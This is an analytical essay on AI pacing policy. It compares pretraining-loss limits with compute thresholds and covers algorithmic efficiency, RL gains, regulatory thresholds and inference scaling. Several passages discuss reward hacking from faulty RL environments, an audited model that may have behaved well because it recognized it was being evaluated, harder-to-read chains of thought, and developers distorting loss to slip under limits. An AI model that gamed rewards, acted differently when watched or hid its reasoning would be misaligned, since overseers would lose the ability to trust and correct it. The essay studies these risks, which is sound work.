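A compute cap lets a developer train more capable models by finding better algorithms, but a loss limit does not. If a developer halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, a cap of 10^26 FLOP lets it train a model that would once have taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a loss limit, it can build the same model as before for less money. An evaluator at METR who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called loss a much better basis for pacing than compute because efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan agrees loss now reflects a model's capabilities far better than total training compute does, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

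Loss also has advantages over benchmarks. It summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number, and it does not reach a maximum within a few years, as test scores tend to. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for yet. It depends much less on opinion than a survey of 18 employees does.

Developers can also measure the loss before RL begins, the stage at which both OpenAI and Anthropic halted training in the summer of 2026. If a run approached a limit, the developer could stop it then, without having to finish the model to find out what it could do. Kaplan adds that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so they would usually know beforehand whether a planned run would cross the limit.

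Loss is harder to verify than compute, because an inspector has to run the unfinished model on the agreed text or trust the developer to do it. Two American companies that already admit outside evaluators could arrange this. In an agreement between the United States and China, inspectors would have the same problem getting access to the model as they would for capability tests.

Loss is also a less direct indicator of harm than a capability test. O’Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss does not show what an agent will do when given access to real systems. O’Shei would test in isolated environments whether a model completes tasks and stays within its permissions. But such tests come later than loss measurements, and they cover only dangers that someone has thought of.

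### Gains from reinforcement learning

Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. He compares each model's loss with its score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI publishes the original index and sets its scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The public scores provide an outside check on Kaplan's.

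| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

A limit at 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was clearly more capable. Its public scores are higher than GPT-4.5's, and the margins of error do not overlap. The difference is that OpenAI used large-scale RL to train o3, but not GPT-4.5, to reason before answering. Faisal reports that Kaplan concludes a model's loss indicates the least it can do but not the most.

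The Claude models support the same point within one company. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic raised their score by 10.5 points with no change in loss. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the frontier, which according to Epoch AI has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. A loss limit during those eight months would not have slowed Anthropic. But the February model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was the company's first to reason at length, and a developer can take that step only once.

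The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 understates the case for loss a little. A model with a lower loss is usually a better starting point for RL, so GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3 if OpenAI had also trained it to reason. As Raschka puts it, pretraining gives a model knowledge, and later training lets it access that knowledge. A regulator worried about what a model could become therefore has some reason to stop the one with the lower loss, although that would have been the wrong one to stop if the concern was the models in use now.

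### The progress that a limit would leave

How much capability could still grow under a loss limit? Ivanov estimated this from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all with parameters that anyone can download. The smallest has 8 billion parameters and the largest a trillion. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version, adjusted it for differences in how the models split text, and fitted a linear formula:

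ECI score = constant − a × loss + b × release date in years

The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores. The value of b, the yearly progress from everything except a lower loss, is 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

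If this holds for the leading companies, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress. A year under the limit would bring slightly more than the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which took OpenAI seven months without a limit. Ivanov does not consider this a decisive objection, since half speed is better than full speed and may be the right speed.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold under a limit, because the developers of the 19 models were free to improve pretraining and later training together. Under a limit, a company would move researchers and chips from pretraining to RL, and progress at a fixed loss would probably be faster than 6.9 points a year. It could also be slower, if RL runs out of gains without better pretrained models. The data can't show which would happen.

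The relation between loss and capability also changes over time. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The public index rose by 27 points over the same period, mostly through RL and the switch to reasoning models. In 2026, according to METR's analysis as reported by 机器之心, OpenAI's loss fell four to ten times faster than before, but the rise in ECI scores did not speed up to match. A regulator who had calculated in 2025 how much capability increased for a given fall in loss would have had the wrong figure a year later.

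One possible reason is that pretraining replaced RL as the main source of gains, so loss began to fall quickly while capability kept rising at about the same rate as before. Another is that the benefits of the new pretrained models have not fully appeared, because developers are still working out how to train them further. In the second case, a limit based on loss would rightly be stricter than current scores suggest is necessary.

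### How easily developers could distort it

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. Some choices in training, and in how the test presents the text, raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model after RL. Customers don't choose a model for its loss, so the company would lose no business. To lower its ECI score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors could catch a lie more easily than they could catch choices that raise the loss. Kaplan does not assume bad faith, since any company facing a limit has reason to prefer methods that happen to leave its loss high.

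Developers normally want good test results, so evaluators check whether the test questions have leaked into the training data. Under a limit based on pretraining loss, training on the agreed text would work against the developer, because it would lower the model's loss and make the model seem closer to the limit than it was. Auditors would instead have to look for a model that predicts text better than its loss figure indicates.

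Stein-Perlman thinks it must be easy to raise the loss while barely harming the capabilities that matter. But Davidmanheim considers a pretrained model's loss harder to distort than most alternatives, except by deliberately sabotaging performance on a particular text. Both could be right, since a careless or mildly tempted company would have little room to mislead, while a determined one would have plenty unless someone inspected its training.

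### The push towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and train them much harder with RL, which would be less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments. If even one rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training can strengthen that behaviour, including a tendency to pursue a high score by any available means. According to 机器之心, some of the recent alignment incidents were connected with faulty environments. Pretraining only trains a model to predict text, and in Anthropic's experience, models that do this better also learn more general lessons from alignment training.

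As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four models that went through the same later stages of training together. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from the weakest pretrained version to the strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan's argument predicts this order, but he calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognized the audit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Kaplan also calls the evidence circumstantial and says there is no reliable science of alignment yet.

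The data also do not test the objection directly, because the four models differ in their pretraining and the objection concerns the amount of RL. To test it, Anthropic would have to give one pretrained model different amounts of RL and audit each version, or compare a weak pretrained model after heavy RL with a strong one after light RL, where both end up equally capable. The audit scores suggest that better pretraining does not harm alignment and may improve it, but they do not measure how much worse a company's models would become if a limit led it to use more RL.

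Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their pretraining loss falls, which is the problem that prompted Pachocki's proposal. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought became somewhat harder to read, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. Kaplan answers that better pretraining also improves the models used as monitors. He concludes that limiting pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted is the greater risk.

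The two chief scientists are weighing different dangers: a model may hide more of its reasoning after more pretraining, and more RL may give it worse aims to hide. Neither scientist has published a measurement that compares the two. Limiting only one of the two stages in an agreement would therefore mean betting that progress through the other is safer. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures.

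### Why the AI Futures Project supports a limit

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project accept most of these objections but still favour a limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess a simple version, under which companies would not train any model with a lower loss than today's models for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

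Pachocki himself had named four difficulties with pretraining loss. It is hard to compare between companies, it isn't tied to tests that anyone can act on, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. On comparability, Larsen and colleagues expect that a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared text for testing all the leading companies' models. They treat the missing link to tests and the unknown floor as problems for deciding when to impose a limit, and they would impose one now because they believe that alignment, security and society's preparations are already inadequate. Someone who thinks current models are safe enough to build on would still need to address both problems.

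Larsen and colleagues take the distortion of loss more seriously. In an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text, because the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other. Auditors would notice this. To catch subtler cases, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. It could also be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company may have good research reasons for changing how it trains. Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would catch the worst abuses and that the companies could then improve the standard. They also consider loss harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it is at least a definite number.

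They are more worried about RL than Ivanov's estimate of half speed would suggest. They find it plausible that RL alone could already turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems despite the limit. A lasting slowdown would therefore have to limit more than pretraining loss. They consider the proposal incomplete for this reason, but think it would do harm only if companies and governments treated it as sufficient and did nothing else. They think a first working standard would more likely make it easier to add others.

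The limit would also create an overhang of better algorithms, which companies would keep discovering but could not yet use in a larger run. Capabilities could jump when the limit ended, or if a company broke it or a rival stole the discoveries. Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI has this effect, and that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms.

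Larsen and colleagues' support for the limit depends on having a fair third party judge compliance, which Pachocki's post does not provide for. It also depends on comparing the limit with having no agreed limit at all, which was the situation when they wrote. Kaplan instead compares it with a fuller set of measures that would avoid its faults, and finds it inadequate.

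## How fast better algorithms erode a fixed compute threshold

A limit on training compute, unlike a limit on pretraining loss, weakens as developers find better methods and data. How long a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP remains useful depends on the speed of this progress. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

### The arithmetic of erosion

Suppose a capability takes C operations to reach today, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year. After t years, a developer needs only:

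compute needed = C / g^t

The table works this out for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly gain (g) | Compute needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 | 10^24 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months | 2.2 years |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with close to 10^25, the European threshold. If they become ten times as efficient each year, matching it would take only 10^24, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow anyone to use.

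The last column matters to inspectors because the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered could perform 10^22 operations in only about a week. Barnett expects compute limits to become infeasible eventually if algorithms keep improving, for example once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

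By the same formula, after t years under a fixed cap of C FLOP, a developer can train a model that would have taken C × g^t FLOP when the cap was set. After two years, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow the equivalent of 9 × 10^26 FLOP if efficiency grew threefold a year, or 10^28 FLOP if it grew tenfold a year.

President Biden's order of October 2023 set the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A capability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP with the methods of that month takes far less in December 2026, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if efficiency has tripled every year and about 8 × 10^22 if it has grown tenfold every year.

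### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They used data on language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it was trained on and its year. The year stands in for the quality of the methods, because a later model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, should have a lower loss. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

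The equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by someone who also worked on the 2024 paper, now calls that assumption clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The 2024 paper also covers only pretraining and stops before the first reasoning models.

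Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied a more direct method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each of twelve score levels, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score.

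The median of the twelve slopes was a 16-fold fall per year. Scher's weighted average across levels was a 57-fold fall per year, rounded to 60 in the title.

Much of the difference comes from one score level, 45, where six models set records within seven months of 2025 and the line through them falls about 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted average drops from 57 to about 25. At the level GPT-4 reached in March 2023, eight models set records over 28 months, and the line through them falls 8.6-fold a year. The very high rates therefore come from short runs of data and are not a sound basis for projections over several years.

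Scher points out that a short run can be misleading. Grok 3 was the first model to reach the level of 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated compute. The difference arose because xAI had used an unusually large amount of compute for Grok 3, not because algorithms had improved that week. A reader objected that Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for the whole result, so Scher repeated the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew the claim.

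Comparing two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba is a simpler check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher, and took about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run despite being smaller, which offsets part of the saving in training each time someone uses it.

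Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. The reader who had objected still thought the method would overstate progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into the training data. But the reader agreed that threefold was too low. For one score level over the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall and the reader forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

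The Epoch AI essay reviews these and other estimates and concludes that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. It describes the evidence as poor, because developers rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to follow over many years. Small samples can also produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute needs fell fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

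*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates, which imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. Their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied loss after pretraining, Amodei guessed in 2025 that overall progress was about fourfold a year, and the third estimate comes from the falling price of running models.

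### Leaders and followers

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating progress at the frontier with catching up to it. Scher measured catching up, or how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls after someone first reaches it. Efficiency at the frontier is how much further the leading developer gets with the same compute.

Catching up is usually faster than getting there first, because a follower knows the goal is achievable, may learn how the leader did it, and can train on text the leader's model has written.

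Frontier efficiency is harder to observe, because it involves a comparison with a model that nobody trained. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how a company probably calculates it. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. From experiments with its 2025 methods at several sizes, it estimates that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies come from calculations of this kind.

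The two rates lead to very different thresholds. With a fourfold yearly gain, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^24 after two years, and with a 16-fold gain, about 4 × 10^23. The higher rate applies to a rule meant to keep an existing dangerous capability from spreading to more developers, while the lower rate is mainly the relevant one for a rule meant to stop the leading developer from training a more capable successor.

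How fast a cap erodes therefore depends on when governments impose it. If they impose it before anyone has trained a model with a given dangerous capability, nobody can copy that model's methods or train on its output, so the compute needed to reach that capability should fall at the slower rate. Once such a model exists, the faster rate applies, especially if outsiders can use or download it. This further supports Barnett's advice to act before a dangerous model exists.

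### Gains that grow with the size of the run

So far the formula has assumed that g is the same for runs of every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models, with up to 29 million parameters, without modern improvements and measuring how much more compute they needed.

Most of the improvements tested were minor, and none saved as much as half the compute on its own. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over an older kind of model, but a model with all the changes achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement.

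The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, the standard design for language models until about 2017, with the transformer, which developers use today. This gain grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one that took both designs more compute. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. Training models on more text relative to their size produced another gain that grew with scale.

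Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in the paper by Ho and colleagues. On a logarithmic scale, the two improvements whose benefits grow with scale account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain. A developer that had kept to small training runs would have gained perhaps 20-fold.

The estimate of progress also depends on which older model is used for comparison. A series of ever larger modern transformers appears to become 63 percent more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays constant at twofold. The yearly growth relative to the LSTM requires no new discovery, because the developer is only training larger models, which benefit more from an old one.

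If much of the measured algorithmic progress came from applying a few discoveries to ever larger runs, a cap on run size would also slow that progress, and so would erode more slowly than the historical rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues point out that large runs also help researchers find out which ideas work at scale. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

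There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, the experiments were tiny, and the Epoch AI essay objects that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated its results across five orders of magnitude. Second, the essay attributes much of recent progress to better training data, since capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. A cap on the size of training runs would do less to prevent progress from better data.

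Davidson expects the correction for recent progress to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and their runs don't grow much in that time. In the invented example, the company could run its 2026 methods with the 10^25 FLOP it used in 2025. If its older methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, the gain at a fixed size is a factor of 2.5 instead of 3.3. Even at that yearly rate, after two and a half years a training run at the cap could match one that would have needed ten times as much compute when the cap was set.

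### Claude models below 10^26

Better algorithms have already eroded the compute thresholds now in law. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote on 4 December 2026 that people overestimate how much compute it takes to train Claude. The count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, so it is close to what California's law requires developers to count.

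Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, so a developer can release it without the report required for frontier models, even if it is the most capable model in the world. The law still covers Anthropic as a company if it has trained at least one model above that threshold.

Anthropic may well have trained some models with more than 10^26 FLOP, since "most" leaves room for exceptions, and the exceptions could be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size of training runs, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having taken more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took around 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 would take around 1.5 × 10^27. These are one person's inferences from prices,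 chips and loss curves. If they are right, the Californian threshold still covers Anthropic's best models but misses others that were at the frontier when they came out.

Kaplan expects the threshold to become less useful. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote in the essay on pretraining loss that a developer might eventually be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. The developer would still need a great deal of compute, but much of it would go to experiments and generating training data. If this is correct, a cap of 10^26 FLOP on each run would no longer slow the leading developers.

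Anthropic supported SB 53, with its 10^26 threshold, as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The change would bring more Claude models under regulation, and publishing Anthropic's training compute figures helps its competitors, so the company is partly arguing against its own interest. But publishing them also advertises its efficiency and strengthens the case for the capability-based law that Amodei wants.

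The disclosure also bears on Sacks's question in October about whether the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill was still the frontier. If some frontier models take considerably less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a threshold far above 10^25 will miss them. The disclosure does not affect Sacks's other complaint, that a low threshold would cover much of Silicon Valley.

The consequences could be more serious for an international cap. backslashN called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. By the estimates given earlier, 10,000 H100s, about the most that might escape detection by satellite, could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in four months. A hidden site could therefore produce a model like some of the leading ones of 2026, if its owners also had Anthropic's methods. Nesov answered that whether this is bad news depends on how much compute the truly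 dangerous capabilities need. Nesov estimated that, even with the best methods now available, a model as capable as Fable 5 would still require about 10^26 FLOP, and one as capable as Fable 5.2 would require more.

### More models above the threshold every year

Better algorithms let developers train capable models with less compute than a threshold specifies, but growing budgets also push more models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will have exceeded various thresholds by the end of each year. The table gives its median forecasts.

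| Training compute above | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9 to 56 |

Kumar and Manning assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models they release. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation a thousand times with varying assumptions. When they applied the method to earlier years, the true counts all fell within its 90 percent intervals.

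The data come from a list of notable models, so the forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high, especially for smaller models. But Kumar and Manning published the forecasts in April 2025, before Anthropic's disclosure. If other developers have also learned to build leading models with less than 10^26 FLOP, fewer models may cross that threshold than forecast. Some models above 10^25 FLOP will also fall outside European law because their developers will not offer them in Europe.

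Whether 165 models above the European threshold would be too many depends on why the threshold exists. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was worrying in 2024, one trained with the same compute in 2028 should be more worrying, because better algorithms will have made it more capable. On this view, all 165 models deserve attention, and the regulator needs more staff. But most of them don't need attention if experience shows that such models do little harm, or if the main danger comes from capabilities that are new to society.

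The distinction matters even more for a cap. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would have forbidden all 165 models, including some that were by then ordinary commercial products.

### Compute as a cost

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, predicted both problems in April 2024. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, starts from the observation that compute is a cost, and firms try to reduce their costs. American banking law applies stricter rules to banks with more capital, but banks generally want to grow, so they have a reason to accept those rules. AI developers, by contrast, already want to use less compute, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so.

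Ball pointed to a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later, with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies cut off from the best American chips had especially strong reasons to economize. Large companies also had reason to, because even a small gain in efficiency could save them millions of dollars.

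Ball concluded that if legislators keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, it will cover only the largest companies, and smaller ones will soon reach the same capabilities without supervision. A fixed threshold, however, would end up covering much of the industry. Ball preferred to drop compute thresholds for regulating models and rely on existing law, voluntary standards and better safety testing, but would have accepted reporting requirements for the very largest training runs.

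Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply to the claim about costs. Developers may want to spend less on a given capability, but the leading ones have generally used their savings to build something more capable. The compute used for frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, according to figures that Kumar and Manning cite, even as algorithms improved. For most of that decade, the most capable models were also among those trained with the most compute. Ball's argument would be much stronger if the leading developers stopped increasing the size of their training runs, which Kaplan now considers possible.

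The dilemma is also less serious if compute is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, because covering much of the industry does little harm when most companies only have to submit a form. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models as the number of covered models rises. This reply does not work for a cap on training compute.

The other half of the dilemma is less of a problem for a limit on successors. Such a limit is meant to hold back the most advanced models, so it hardly matters at first that it covers only a few large companies. Smaller companies will reach the same capabilities later, and the limit is meant to provide that delay. But if the compute needed to match a given capability falls tenfold each year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current capabilities in only a year.

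### Lowering, linking or reviewing the threshold

A legislature could write the erosion formula into law, so that the threshold falls by a set factor every year. Developers would know the threshold years ahead, and the legislature wouldn't have to pass a new act each time it changed. But the legislature would have to choose g, and any error in it would compound. If the law assumes a threefold yearly gain and the true gain is tenfold, after two years the threshold stands at 1.1 × 10^25, while the capability it was meant to catch can be reached with only 10^24. The threshold is then 11 times too high. The opposite mistake would make it 11 times too low.

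Lowering the threshold also makes the number of models above it grow faster. If the threshold started at 10^26 at the end of 2026 and dropped to about 10^25 by the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models above it would be about 165 instead of 81. After two more years of tripling efficiency, the threshold would be near 10^24, and a run that size would cost about $1.4 million at the prices assumed earlier. Lowering the threshold on a schedule therefore suits a rule that imposes light duties or exempts small companies. If the threshold were a cap, lowering it would gradually forbid training that many universities and start-ups could afford, which is why MIRI's researchers would rather restrict research on algorithms to keep g small.

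A threshold linked to the largest training run so far avoids this growth. Kumar and Manning give the example of a regulator that updates its list every three months and covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 percent intervals running from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around a count that steady.

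A linked threshold becomes less likely to cover models with a particular dangerous capability, because the threshold rises with the largest run while the compute needed for that capability falls. If one company trained a model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next one, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for everybody. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would then be exempt, although some of them were at the frontier. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

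A threshold linked to the largest training run is most useful for finding the models most likely to have unfamiliar capabilities. The leader's successor will normally be among them, because it is usually at least as large as its predecessor. A linked threshold works poorly as a cap. A cap at a tenth of the largest run would ban models much smaller than those already in use, and a cap at the size of the largest run would let every rival catch up with the leader.

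Periodic review replaces the fixed rule with judgement. Regulators can look at what models of a given size can do and raise or lower the threshold, as the European Commission may. They can lower it after a disclosure like Anthropic's, or raise it if a class of models proves harmless. A power only to raise the threshold, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, addresses the growing number of models but not better algorithms.

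The main drawback of review is delay. If a review and the legislation that follows take two years, the threshold will be nine times too high by the time it changes if efficiency triples each year, and a hundred times too high if efficiency grows tenfold a year. In California, a department gives yearly advice and the Legislature then has to act, which could easily take that long. An agency that can change the threshold itself within a few months would keep the error to a factor of two or three, even if efficiency grew tenfold a year.

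Such an agency would still need better evidence than outsiders have now. Davidson asks AI companies to publish how their newest methods compare with the previous year's at the same scale of compute. A regulator could then lower the threshold by a measured amount instead of guessing between 3 and 60. But these self-reported figures would describe progress at the frontier, so the regulator would still have to track separately how quickly everyone else was catching up.

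## Capability that a count of training compute misses

Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of training compute. Developers also gain capability from computation that a count of the training run leaves out. They run experiments and generate training data before the final run begins, and they can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. A finished model can do more if it uses more computation for each task.

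### Computation while the model works

A model that works longer on a task can check its results, correct mistakes and try another approach. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how much this helps with hacking tasks. It estimates each model's 80 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. When the institute raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the time horizon of the strongest models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

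The extra computation is tiny compared with training. At two operations per active parameter per token, a model with 200 billion active parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP to process 50 million tokens. That is less than a millionth of the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train it in the earlier example.

The benefit varies greatly between tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models much larger budgets than usual:

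| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. The software result is less discouraging than it looks because the usual budget was already large. HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens barely help. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

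Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most recent progress comes from computation at the time of use. But Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models also use more tokens because they take on larger tasks. A model with too low a token limit can't finish a large task, just as a person given two hours can't finish a 14-hour job. On this reading, part of the jump in AISI's results reflects ability that the model already had but couldn't show under the lower limit.

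A regulator who chose a compute threshold from tests with small token budgets would set it too high. METR (2026) notes that a score at one fixed budget is not a satisfactory measure where results keep improving with larger budgets. The error also grows over time, because newer models gain more from large budgets. AISI found that the recent trend in hacking ability was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

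### Improvement beyond the computation seen in training

A developer's training records may not show how much a model will improve with extra computation. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of computation per task they used in training from models that keep improving beyond it. Suppose a model used at most 100,000 tokens per task during RL. If it is the first kind, it will do no better with a million tokens than with 100,000. If it shows what Tillman calls "compute extrapolation", its results will keep improving at a million tokens or more.

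A few unusually long training tasks could distort this comparison, so Tillman sets the reference point at the 99th percentile. If 99 percent of the training compute went to tasks that each used at most N operations, extrapolation means improvement beyond N. The ceiling of extrapolation is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If the trend predicts a gain of 10 points and the model gains 5, the slope is 0.5.

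Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were of the limited kind, and that developers began to master extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. AISI's tests fit this timing. Since November 2025, AISI has found that new models can productively use 10 to 50 times the tokens that hacking evaluations usually allow. This evidence is indirect because it compares the models' token use with evaluation budgets, not with the computation they used per task in training, which outsiders rarely know.

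If a model stops improving beyond some inference budget, the developer can test it at that budget and measure close to its full ability. A model that extrapolates may keep improving at every practical budget. Two models with the same training compute could then differ greatly in what they achieve for a user willing to spend heavily.

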